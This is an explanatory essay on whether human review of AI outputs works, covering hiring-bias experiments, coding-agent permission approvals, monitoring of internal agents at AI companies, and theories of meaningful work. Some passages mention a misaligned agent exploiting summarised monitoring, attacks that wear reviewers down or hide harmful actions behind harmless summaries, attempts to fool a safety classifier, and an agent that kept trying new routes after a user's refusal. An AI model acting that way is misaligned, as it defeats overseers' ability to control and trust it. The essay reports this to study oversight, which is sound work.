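None of this works unless somebody can say which outputs are wrong, and people often disagree about which outputs are unfair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) gives an example in which ten women and ten men apply for a job, and three of the women and four of the men get an interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which may count as unfair under the standard chosen by the software's provider. But inviting one more woman would have closed the gap, and the overseer or a supervisor may have good reasons to consider the result fair. Until the employer settles whose standard applies, it cannot calculate *H* or *F* for unfair outputs.

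### The staffing sum

Reviewing 1,000 cases at three minutes each, half the time allowed for reading an application in the earlier example, takes 50 hours. If the 1,000 cases arrive every day instead of every week, the employer needs more than six people reviewing for eight hours without a break. The recruiter in the example catches 20 errors in those 50 hours, or one every two and a half hours.

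Whether checking is a good use of time depends on how much harm an error would do. *Counting the Bandages (2026)* describes a case where checking a company's financial statement line by line takes 27 minutes and missing an error means losing 10 hours. Checking everything saves time only if the chance of an error is above 4.5% (27 minutes divided by 600). The reviewer in this experiment was an AI model, and it nearly always checked either everything or nothing, switching close to the break-even point. A company that reasons the same way will stop checking a system once the system is reliable enough, which is sensible if the company has judged the harm from errors correctly. Companies may well misjudge it when most of the harm falls on somebody else, such as a rejected applicant.

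Better tools can reduce both errors and review time. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments (2026)*, people who reviewed court filings with an AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 24% to 34% less time. A similar saving would cut the 50 hours to between 33 and 38, but that would not be nearly enough to keep up with work that arrives a thousand times faster.

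### When nobody can check every item

A person cannot check an AI system's work item by item when it is too fast, too long or too specialised. A recruiter cannot stop an automated message that goes out in a fraction of a second. In a long task, an early mistake can affect every later step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts software, where a program can often test the output, with law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess it. A company that bought the AI because it was short of lawyers will not have enough of them to check its work.

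AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human input, can have all three problems at once. Suppose the employer replaces its ranking software with an agent that finds candidates, writes to them, arranges interviews and updates their files. If the agent takes 40 actions per candidate and a recruiter needs 15 seconds to approve each, approval takes ten minutes, compared with six to read the application. The recruiter would also approve small steps, most of them harmless on their own, without seeing what they add up to. Darapaneni and colleagues consider approving every action "impossible by construction" for agents that plan and act over long tasks.

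At companies that build the most advanced AI, people already review only a small fraction of what internal AI agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects what these companies have published about those agents. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Its automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50 of them. At OpenAI, only 0.001% to 0.01% of agents' internal coding sessions went to a person for review.

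Reviewing only flagged transcripts is far from checking everything. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. At three minutes each, reading them all would take between 62,500 and 125,000 people working 40 hours a week. Reading only the roughly 100,000 flagged ones would take 125 people. Three minutes is probably far too short for a transcript of a long task, but the smaller number suggests that the amount of human review is partly a choice about spending. There is pressure to reduce that review, since Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person.

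The people who do read transcripts rely on other AI systems to select and summarise them. This limits what overseers know, because a person reading a summary that looks accurate cannot tell what it left out. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, worry that a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could take advantage of this. There is no proof that harmful actions are getting through just because people review a tiny share of the work, but oversight does depend almost entirely on the monitors.

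### What each alternative gives up

Companies that cannot check everything can sample the work, wait for alerts, limit what the system may do, or review results in bulk.

A random sample is the quickest way to learn how often a system goes wrong. A random 100 of the 1,000 rejections would take the recruiter five hours to read and would include, on average, four of the 40 errors. The recruiter would catch about two, and the other 38 wrongly rejected applicants would stay rejected. Sampling therefore works well for systemic oversight but does little for individual applicants. It is also poor at finding rare problems. If one transcript in a thousand contained a serious problem, a random sample of 50 would miss them all 95% of the time.

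Alerts direct people's attention to the cases most likely to be wrong, but people who rely only on alerts miss the errors the detector cannot find. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI (2026)* simulated payment errors in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, and compared reviewing only the cases an AI flagged with also doing some ordinary review of the rest. Even when the AI flagged every error it was capable of detecting, 21 jurisdictions met their target with flags alone, compared with 27 when staff also reviewed unflagged cases. Some types of error never triggered a flag, however well the AI detected others. Too many alerts also wear people out. Agents pose a further difficulty because an unusual action may be harmless and a harmful one may look routine.

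Limits on what an agent can do work even when nobody is watching. For example, the employer could let its agent draft rejections but not send them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, combined limits with supervision. It asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Where possible, the software that carries out the agent's requests should enforce the limits, because an agent may fail to follow an instruction. Limits make the agent less useful, and the company has to foresee which actions are dangerous. Confirmations also bring back the problem of tired reviewers. Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks that wear people down with requests for approval, or that hide a harmful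 action behind a harmless-looking summary. Microsoft has argued for sending people only the actions that have a high impact or that the system is uncertain about. This saves attention but relies on the system to identify both kinds of action.

Reviewing aggregate results can reveal harm that is invisible in any single case. The imaginary lender's agent infers from customers' names whether they are women, without being asked to. Darapaneni and colleagues built an artificial log of 6,000 accounts to show how an audit could find this. Among customers with equal risk, the agent proposed freezing accounts or other adverse action about six percentage points more often for those it took to be women. The researchers had planted this bias, so the exercise shows only that the method can find it. The employee with 96 seconds per proposal could not have found it, because each proposal looked reasonable.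 But by the time a pattern appears in the totals, some customers have already lost access to their accounts. The lender also needs a log of what the agent did and why, because risk scores alone would not reveal that it was inferring gender.

Since these methods miss different things, it makes sense to combine them according to what is at stake. The employer could block its agent from sending rejections, have recruiters read each one before it goes out, sample the agent's routine messages, and compare interview rates between groups every month. Recruiters would then spend their limited hours on the decisions that matter most to applicants. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that such arrangements fail when it is unclear who should escalate a problem and to whom. If the monthly figures look wrong, someone needs the authority to switch the agent off and needs to know that doing so is their job.

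## Does human review catch AI errors in practice?

Reviewers catch some errors, but in most recent experiments they catch far fewer than an employer relying on them would want. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 earlier experiments, found that people working with AI did better on average than people working alone. But they did worse than either the person or the AI, whichever was better, would have done alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. The pair tended to beat both the person and the AI when the person was better to begin with, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

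Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI has improved a great deal since then, so a reviewer probably now makes results worse in more tasks. Newer studies have also examined whether reviewers correct discrimination and whether they stop an AI agent from doing something dangerous.

### Recruiters and bankers with a fair or a biased AI

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran in the summer of 2023. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were drawn from 528 members of the public who had already done two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes.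 In the other, they received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if the borrower had repaid more.

The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided on their own, 474 got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 got them from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told the two AI groups which kind they had, and warned the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

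The warning seems to have made no difference. Professionals followed the two AIs equally often, though not very often, and rated them as equally fair. Even when the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. How much people said they had relied on the AI was unrelated to how often they had followed it.

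| | Loan repaid (100 units lent) | Sums done by the person hired |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Professionals with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Always following the generic AI | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Always following the fair AI | 114.9 | 61.2 |

The last two rows may overstate how well the AI performed, because the researchers did not test it on a separate group of applicants. Still, neither AI improved the professionals' choices, which were no better than random without AI. The professionals in this experiment rejected nearly half of the AI's recommendations, but their rejections did not single out its mistakes. A company that saw its recruiters reject as many might wrongly conclude that oversight was working well.

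The fair AI reduced gender bias, but that bias was against men. Without AI, the professionals favoured women, who won about 54% of the time when competing with a similar man. The professionals also favoured applicants from their own country by about 3.5 percentage points. The fair AI did not remove this bias, as German professionals still preferred Germans even though the AI ignored where applicants came from.

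The generic AI pushed choices towards men and Germans. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that this AI turned the bias against men into a bias against women. The main text of the longer report describes a reduction in gender bias overall, with a reversal among male professionals. In both accounts, the generic AI reduced Italians' chances of being chosen. So although each professional ignored a lot of the AI's advice, some of the discrimination in that advice still affected the applicants.

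Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, the tendency to accept it too readily. Either can defeat oversight, because an overseer who accepts everything lets the AI's errors through, and one who rejects advice for the wrong reasons adds new errors. In this study, the professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it.

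Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest one reason they did not do more to correct the AI. They saw their job as representing the employer, and put its interests before their own view of fairness. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one German banker told Gaudeul and colleagues. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Interviews with thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are, but someone who thinks fairness is the employer's responsibility may lack the motive that Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs.

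The experiment is weaker evidence about experienced recruiters doing their normal work, because guessing how many sums a stranger can do from their age and income is not part of a recruiter's job. The researchers also deliberately gave the AI and the professionals the same information about each applicant. In a real company, a recruiter may know something the software does not, such as why the last person left the job, and this is one of the better reasons for having a recruiter check its output.

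### When the AI breaks a tie

In another hiring experiment, at the University of Washington, people followed the AI much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen CVs for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. In each round, a participant had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Two were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similarly good CVs. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so the researchers could discard the answers of anyone not paying attention. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student association, signalled each candidate's race.

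Participants first chose candidates without AI, then with simulated AI recommendations that showed no, moderate or severe bias. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of three real language models. Since participants had to pick three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group. The table shows how often they favoured the white candidates for the better-paid jobs.

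| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Unbiased | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards the other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards the other candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants reproduced its preferences almost exactly. Kyra Wilson, who led the study, said people were "perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases" unless the bias was obvious, according to HR Dive. Even when the bias was as obvious as possible, participants moved only about ten percentage points away from the AI. The results for the lower-paid jobs were similar, at 85% and 14% for severe bias in the two directions.

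Even participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were strongly influenced by them in their choices when the AI was severely biased against white candidates for better-paid jobs. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that participants' hiring experience, knowledge of AI in hiring, or beliefs about race affected how far they followed the AI.

These participants were not professional recruiters. The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI, and no single recommendation was clearly a mistake. If the software recommends the two white candidates for a post, a recruiter who finds both well qualified has no reason to object. The bias appears only when someone compares many such recommendations, so it would be unfair to blame the recruiter for missing it.

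That may also explain why people followed the AI so much more often here than in the European experiment. The Washington participants were in a hurry and had little else to help them choose between the good candidates. The European professionals could see six facts about each applicant and had opinions about most of those facts. Both results fit the idea that the AI's advice has the most influence when reviewers have no other reason to choose, but this is a guess, because the two experiments differed in many other ways.

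### Approving what an AI agent does

Errors by AI agents are sometimes easier to define than unfair hiring, because everyone would agree that deleting the wrong database is a mistake. Coding agents commonly ask the user for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is a problem only if users also approve the harmful ones.

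Through a research vendor, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, though approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

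An automated check by an AI classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it had let through. Adding human review to the automated check would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

Anthropic was using its own data to justify a product decision, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have checked commands less carefully. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss on these grounds. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker because users had chosen their own settings and an AI model graded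 the harm.

Many users have stopped reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, it might show a command to run a setup script but not what the script would do, so reading the request carefully would not help much.

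People without a technical background also let a lot through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and files. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action one at a time let about 40% of those seven through. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they had only 18 requests to review and the requests described actions in plain language. Some participants may also have been happy for the agent to do a little extra.

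Users do pay attention to some things, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but users can at least see from a plan what the agent is trying to do. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* similarly reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, a kind of oversight that counting approvals would miss.

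### Review in name only

A company can also organize work in a way that makes proper review impossible. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system used by the large American health insurer Cigna. The software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for that diagnosis, and sent mismatches to a doctor to reject. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

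Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it covered common, low-cost procedures and helped to pay doctors faster. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care, and that patients could appeal. Some of this is reasonable, since a doctor may not need to study a file to see that two codes do not match. But in that case the doctor's signature adds no medical judgement, and a patient who receives the bill is still worse off.

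Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, including the claim that their health plans had promised a decision by a medical director and that Cigna's process did not provide one. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

### Should rules rely on reviewers at all?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that cases of failed review should change how governments regulate. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. His first objection is that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. He had seen this in a 2019 experiment with Yiling Chen, in which people judged defendants before trial with the help of a risk score. Darapaneni and colleagues recount that in some conditions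 the score widened the racial disparity in participants' decisions.

Green also objects that the policies do harm even when everyone follows them. A promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When the system then hurts someone, the blame falls on the official who failed to catch the error instead of on the agency that bought the system or the firm that built it. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but Green thinks the rules themselves help create it.

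He would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. For the imaginary employer, this would mean testing, before the ranking software goes live, whether its recruiters can spot bad rejections. If they could not, the employer would have to improve the software or do without it, and could not cite the recruiters' review as a sufficient safeguard.

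Defenders of oversight reply that catching errors is only part of its purpose. *Better together* gives three reasons for oversight: people can correct bias and error, answer for a decision when an AI system cannot, and bring empathy and knowledge of someone's circumstances. The experiments mostly test the first. Participants in the European and Washington studies had no useful facts that the AI lacked, so the results could not show what a recruiter might gain from talking with an applicant. Someone who has lost a job or a loan may also want a person to hear them out, whatever the error rate.

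This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abolish human review, but Green's argument does not require abolishing it. If an employer defends its reviewers because they know the applicants' circumstances, it should be able to show that they have this information, have time to use it, and sometimes change a decision because of it. Cigna's doctors had 1.2 seconds to review each case. Accountability is an even weaker argument for human review when the person who answers for a decision had no real chance to change it.

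*Better together* also finds that the EU's AI Act only partly puts these aims into practice. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* reaches a position close to Green's through a different argument. It keeps human oversight but calls for continuous and rigorous testing of whether it works, since untested oversight may make matters worse for the people affected. An employer probably needs both Green's test before adoption and this later testing, because reviewers who do well in a trial may do worse after a year of routine approvals.

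### What has been tried to make reviewers better

Some evidence supports making people think before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways to do this, including asking people to decide first and making them wait for the AI's suggestion. People relied less on wrong suggestions than when the AI gave its answer with an explanation, but they disliked the designs that worked best. An employer could hide the software's score until a recruiter has formed a view, but should expect complaints and slower work.

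Explaining an AI's advice has a mixed record in helping people catch its errors. Some of the experiments that Wilson and colleagues review found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice, especially in difficult tasks, while others found that the effect depended on the type of explanation. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals saw how the AI had graded every characteristic of every applicant. Those who used the generic AI could see that it marked women down, but they followed it as often as others followed the fair one. The explanations may also have misled them slightly, since they gave some participants the impression that the AI considered each characteristic separately, when it could take combinations into account.

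The Washington study tested something close to bias training. Before choosing candidates, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links a racial group with high or low status. Choices that went against racial stereotypes rose by about 13%. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The researchers also did not check whether it lasted beyond the session. This evidence alone is not enough to justify buying a training course.

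In an older experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance (*Accountability and Automation Bias*, 2000). Other kinds of accountability may not help, since a recruiter who has to answer for the number of applications processed has a reason to check less.

In Yan's experiment, letting users set rules in advance reduced the number of permission requests but let more of the agent's overreach through. One group could decide beforehand whether the agent may spend money, send or publish information, delete things, or read private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule. The number of requests fell from 18 to about 11, but this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who reviewed every action. They had chosen "ask" for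 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then said yes when the agent asked. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

Improving approval requests might help more than reducing their number. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether an action can be undone, so that users can save their attention for actions that can't be. One practitioner had refused several requests, but the agent kept trying other approaches, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it respected the original refusal. To fix that, the agent would have to treat a refusal as applying to the goal and not just to one command, so a clearer request would not be enough.

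Automated checking has produced the largest measured improvement, though mainly for clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic's classifier missed 12% of the synthetic examples Apollo Research used to try to fool it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In Yan's experiment, automated review let through about 46% of unwanted everyday actions, such as reading private messages, slightly more than people did when they approved each action. A classifier can recognise a command that wipes a disk, but people differ on whether they want an agent to read their messages. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

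In hiring, the most effective change was to the AI's recommendations, before reviewers saw them. When the Washington researchers replaced severely biased recommendations with unbiased ones, the share of participants who favoured white candidates for better-paid jobs fell from 90% to 49%, without any training. In the European experiment, removing gender and nationality from the AI had a smaller effect and left the professionals' own nationality bias in place. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends monitoring the final decisions as well as the AI, giving reviewers data on their own biases, and setting clearer rules for overrides. The experiment gives employers a reason to consider these measures, but it did not test whether they work.

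## What makes work meaningful, and can it be measured?

Several of the measures that help reviewers catch errors would also change their daily work. For instance, a recruiter who has to form a view of a candidate before seeing the software's score may find that more interesting than approving scores. To judge whether such a change improves the job, an employer needs some idea of what makes work meaningful. How worthwhile a job feels to the person doing it can differ from how worthwhile it is.

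### Is it up to the worker?

On the subjective view, work is meaningful if the person doing it finds it meaningful. Althorpe explains in *What is Meaningful Work?* that this view is attractive because anything meaningful has to be meaningful for somebody, and the person who does the work seems the right one to ask. A tax accountant may find tax returns meaningful while a professional surfer would not, and it would be odd to tell either that they were mistaken. Much of the research in psychology and management defines meaningful work this way, which makes it easy to measure because researchers can ask workers directly.

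Althorpe agrees that work must feel meaningful to be meaningful, but argues that the feeling isn't enough. If it were, a company could make drudgery meaningful just by persuading workers that it is. Pickers in an Amazon warehouse scan items and put them in bins for a whole shift, and some museum guards sit in empty rooms for weeks. People can come to find jobs like these meaningful for reasons that have little to do with the work itself. The employer may encourage the feeling because it raises productivity, for instance by putting slogans on the walls and calling everyone a "team member". The worker may be comparing the job with a worse one, or with being unemployed and worrying about the rent. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for cases where people adjust what they want to what they can get.

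In *What Makes Work Meaningful?*, Mortimer tests the subjective view by imagining a job of mindless, pointless drudgery that comes with a pill to make it feel extremely meaningful. Someone who wants meaningful work could reasonably turn this job down, even knowing that no other job would feel as good. Mortimer also cites interviews in which zookeepers said their work mattered because it helped conservation. If they learned that it harmed conservation, they would surely agree that they had been wrong to think it mattered. The zookeeper example is the better argument because it relies on the workers' own standard rather than a philosopher's opinion of their job.

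Outsiders can also be too quick to suspect that a contented worker has merely adapted. *The Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) For Meaningful Work* (Bankins and Formosa, 2023) mentions research on NASA, whose leaders presented the agency's goals in a way that let staff connect mopping a floor with putting a man on the moon. The cleaners believed nothing false, since a space agency does need clean floors, even if the message may look like the slogans in the warehouse. Althorpe could still object that mopping leaves little room for skill.

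### Is it something about the job?

Many political philosophers who write about meaningful work emphasise autonomy. They hold that meaningful work requires intelligence and initiative and leaves workers considerable freedom over how to do it. Some add that it gives workers a democratic say in how the company is run. Althorpe explains that skill matters because skilled work involves choices, so the worker and others can recognise the result as that worker's own, whereas nobody could tell which picker had put an item in a bin.

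But skilled work can be pointless. Althorpe borrows the anthropologist David Graeber's example of office workers who make mind maps that nobody will see, and concludes that meaningful work also has to contribute something. The worker should help decide what it contributes and to whom. By this standard, explaining to a recruiter that good hiring helps the company would not be enough. The recruiter would also need a say in what the company counts as a good candidate, which may already be fixed in the ranking software.

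Mortimer objects that a list of job features leaves out the person doing the job. Many mathematicians want a theorem to be proved and also want to be the one who proves it. Newton and Leibniz, for example, quarrelled over who had discovered calculus. Mortimer therefore argues that work gets its meaning from people's commitments, such as to teaching or to reducing poverty, which give them reasons to do the work that other people don't have. An employer can't give someone a commitment, but it can take away the part of the job they were committed to.

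In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (2010) argues that an activity gives life meaning only when it both engages a person and is worth engaging in. This accounts for the examples of the pill and the mind maps, but two of the book's commentators, Nomy Arpaly and Jonathan Haidt, question whether we need criteria of objective value at all. Such criteria also raise the question of who would apply them to somebody else's job.

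Van der Deijl (2024) makes the most useful suggestion for a company, arguing that Wolf's combination leads to implausible judgments about work and that "meaningful work" covers two separate values. The best jobs have both, and lacking one is a different problem from lacking the other. A bored surgeon's job and a contented warehouse picker's job would both fail a combined test, but the surgeon may need a different post, while the picker's job needs redesigning. An employer can tell which problem it has if it records the two values separately.

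### Five dimensions and three paths

Bankins and Formosa also want work to be both personally significant and worthwhile. To find out what AI might change, they divide meaningful work into five dimensions, which they draw from earlier research:

- task integrity: doing a whole piece of work instead of fragments
- skill cultivation and use: using a range of skills and developing them
- task significance: seeing how the work benefits other people
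- autonomy: deciding how to do the work, free from intrusive monitoring
- belongingness: feeling connected to other people through the work

They then describe three ways AI can affect these dimensions: it can take over some of people's tasks, leave them tending the machine, or amplify what they already do.

When AI takes over a task, its effect on how meaningful the job is depends mostly on the work the person is left with. One example is software that shortlists job applicants. Shortlisting is a complex and important part of recruitment, so a recruiter who is given routine work in its place has a more fragmented job that uses fewer skills. If the recruiter is given equally demanding work instead, the software may do no harm or even improve the job.

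Tending an AI system can mean two different jobs. "Managing the machine" involves training the system, explaining its outputs to others and coordinating its work with the rest of the organisation, which can be varied and skilled. "Minding the machine" means labelling data or checking outputs one at a time, and is usually fragmented and dull. A recruiter who clicks through a queue of recommendations is minding the machine, even if their job title is "AI manager". Managing can also be less meaningful than the job it replaces. Metro drivers who moved to supervising driverless trains gained administrative responsibility, but they were no longer directly responsible for passengers' safety and found the work less significant overall.

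With amplification, people keep doing their original job but have better help. For example, the AI system Corti analyses callers' answers and recommends what emergency operators should do. Bankins and Formosa expect this path to do the most good, but mainly for people who already have skilled and well-paid jobs. The same system can also put different people on different paths. In a call centre, software that evaluates every call gives the quality team better information but keeps the operators under constant surveillance. A company that averaged the effects over its whole staff could miss this difference.

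Bankins and Formosa reason from earlier research and examples, and did not measure these effects in workplaces. *The impacts of generative AI on the meaningfulness of creative work* (2026) adds that changes in the dimensions of meaningful work can reinforce or compensate for one another. A company would then need to know how much of a gain in skill makes up for a loss of autonomy. Psychologists proposed a formula for this in the 1970s.

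### A formula for a motivating job

The formula belongs to the Job Characteristics Model, which Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, developed to explain why some jobs motivate people and others don't. They argued that people are motivated when they learn that they personally have done well at something they care about. Three characteristics of a job (skill variety, task identity and task significance) make the work feel meaningful. Autonomy makes people feel responsible for the results, and feedback tells them what the results are. With each characteristic scored from 1 to 7,

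motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Within the brackets, a high score can make up for a low one. Autonomy and feedback multiply the bracketed value because Hackman and Oldham thought people would have little motivation of their own if they had no freedom or never found out how well they had done. The result ranges from 1 to 343.

An inspector in a brake factory might choose which parts to test, measure them, and trace any fault back to the machine that caused it. If a camera system then takes over the detection, the inspector only confirms or rejects the parts it flags.

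| Characteristic | What it means | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | The job uses different skills | 5 | 2 |
| Task identity | The worker does a whole piece of work with a visible result | 5 | 3 |
| Task significance | The work affects other people's lives | 6 | 6 |
| Autonomy | The worker decides when and how to do it | 5 | 2 |
| Feedback | The work itself reveals how well it is going | 5 | 3 |

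The score is 16/3 × 5 × 5, or about 133, before the change and 11/3 × 2 × 3, or 22, afterwards. Task significance stays at 6 because a faulty brake is just as dangerous. Hackman and Oldham used a similar example. They expected people who tighten nuts on aircraft brakes to find their work more meaningful than people who fill boxes with paper clips.

Only the bracketed part of the motivating potential formula concerns meaningfulness, and it falls from 5.3 to 3.7. Most of the drop in motivating potential from 133 to 22 comes from the loss of autonomy and feedback.

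### Why a company shouldn't multiply

Hackman and Oldham tested the model on 658 employees who did 62 different jobs in seven organisations. People in jobs with higher scores reported more motivation and satisfaction. Job scores were much more weakly related to managers' ratings of the employees' work, with a correlation of 0.24 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The employees had described their jobs and their satisfaction in the same questionnaire, which may have inflated the link between job scores and reported motivation and satisfaction.

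Adding the five scores predicted people's reactions slightly better than multiplying them. The sum had correlations of 0.51 with motivation, 0.52 with general satisfaction and 0.67 with satisfaction with personal growth, compared with 0.46, 0.49 and 0.63 for the formula. Hackman and Oldham considered these differences too small to matter in practice, which is a reason to prefer the simpler method. Later reviews have also found that adding predicts people's reactions at least as well as multiplying. Researchers have still kept using the formula. *An Evaluation of the Hackman and Oldham Research* (Casey, Hilton and Schmidt, 2022) uses motivating potential scores to compare companies with the original data.

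Some of the trouble comes from multiplying, which magnifies errors in the answers. If the inspector had rated autonomy and feedback each half a point higher before the change, the score would have been 161 instead of 133, or 21% higher, while the sum would have risen by only 4%. Multiplying also assumes that the scale has a true zero. The inspector's score fell to a sixth of what it was, but if the same seven answers were numbered from 0 to 6, the same change in the job would lower the score from 69 to 5, or to a thirteenth.

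The two methods can rank the same two jobs differently. A job that scores 4 on everything gets 64 from the formula, while one that scores 7 on everything except autonomy, where it scores 1, gets only 49. Adding the scores reverses the order, giving 20 and 29. Some people would want the second job and others would hate it, so a company should keep the five scores separate. In the inspector's case, the separate scores show that variety and autonomy fell furthest.

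The imaginary employer reserved a third of its recruiters' hours for filling posts from start to finish, but Hackman and Oldham's data suggest that doing a whole task adds very little meaning by itself. When they estimated how much each characteristic contributed to the feeling of meaningfulness, task identity, or doing a whole task, had a weight of only 0.05, compared with 0.30 for skill variety and 0.27 for task significance. Filling posts from start to finish may still help recruiters if it gives them more varied work, but the employer should check that they are using more skills and not just filling in more of the forms.

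### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no place for colleagues or for exhaustion. Parker and Knight (2024), in *The SMART model of work design*, cover both. They sort the characteristics of a job into five categories:

- stimulating: varied tasks and skills, information to process and problems to solve
- mastery: feedback from the job and from other people, and a clear role
- autonomous: freedom over decisions, timing and methods
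- relational: support from others, work that matters to people, and contact with those who benefit
- tolerable: not too much work, no conflicting roles, and little conflict between work and home

They tested this grouping by checking statistically whether employees' answers clustered as the model predicted (Oeij, 2025). Transformative Work Design now calls the third category "agency" on its website about the model, *SMART Work Design*. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) use the model to design software for overseers because it connects people's psychological needs with job features that a designer can change.

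The three accounts cover much of the same ground, but each has gaps.

| What the job offers | Hackman and Oldham | Bankins and Formosa | Parker and Knight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied use of skills | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A whole piece of work | Yes | Yes | No |
| Benefit to other people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom over how to work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knowing how well one is doing | Yes | No | Yes |
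| Ties with other people | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bearable demands | No | No | Yes |

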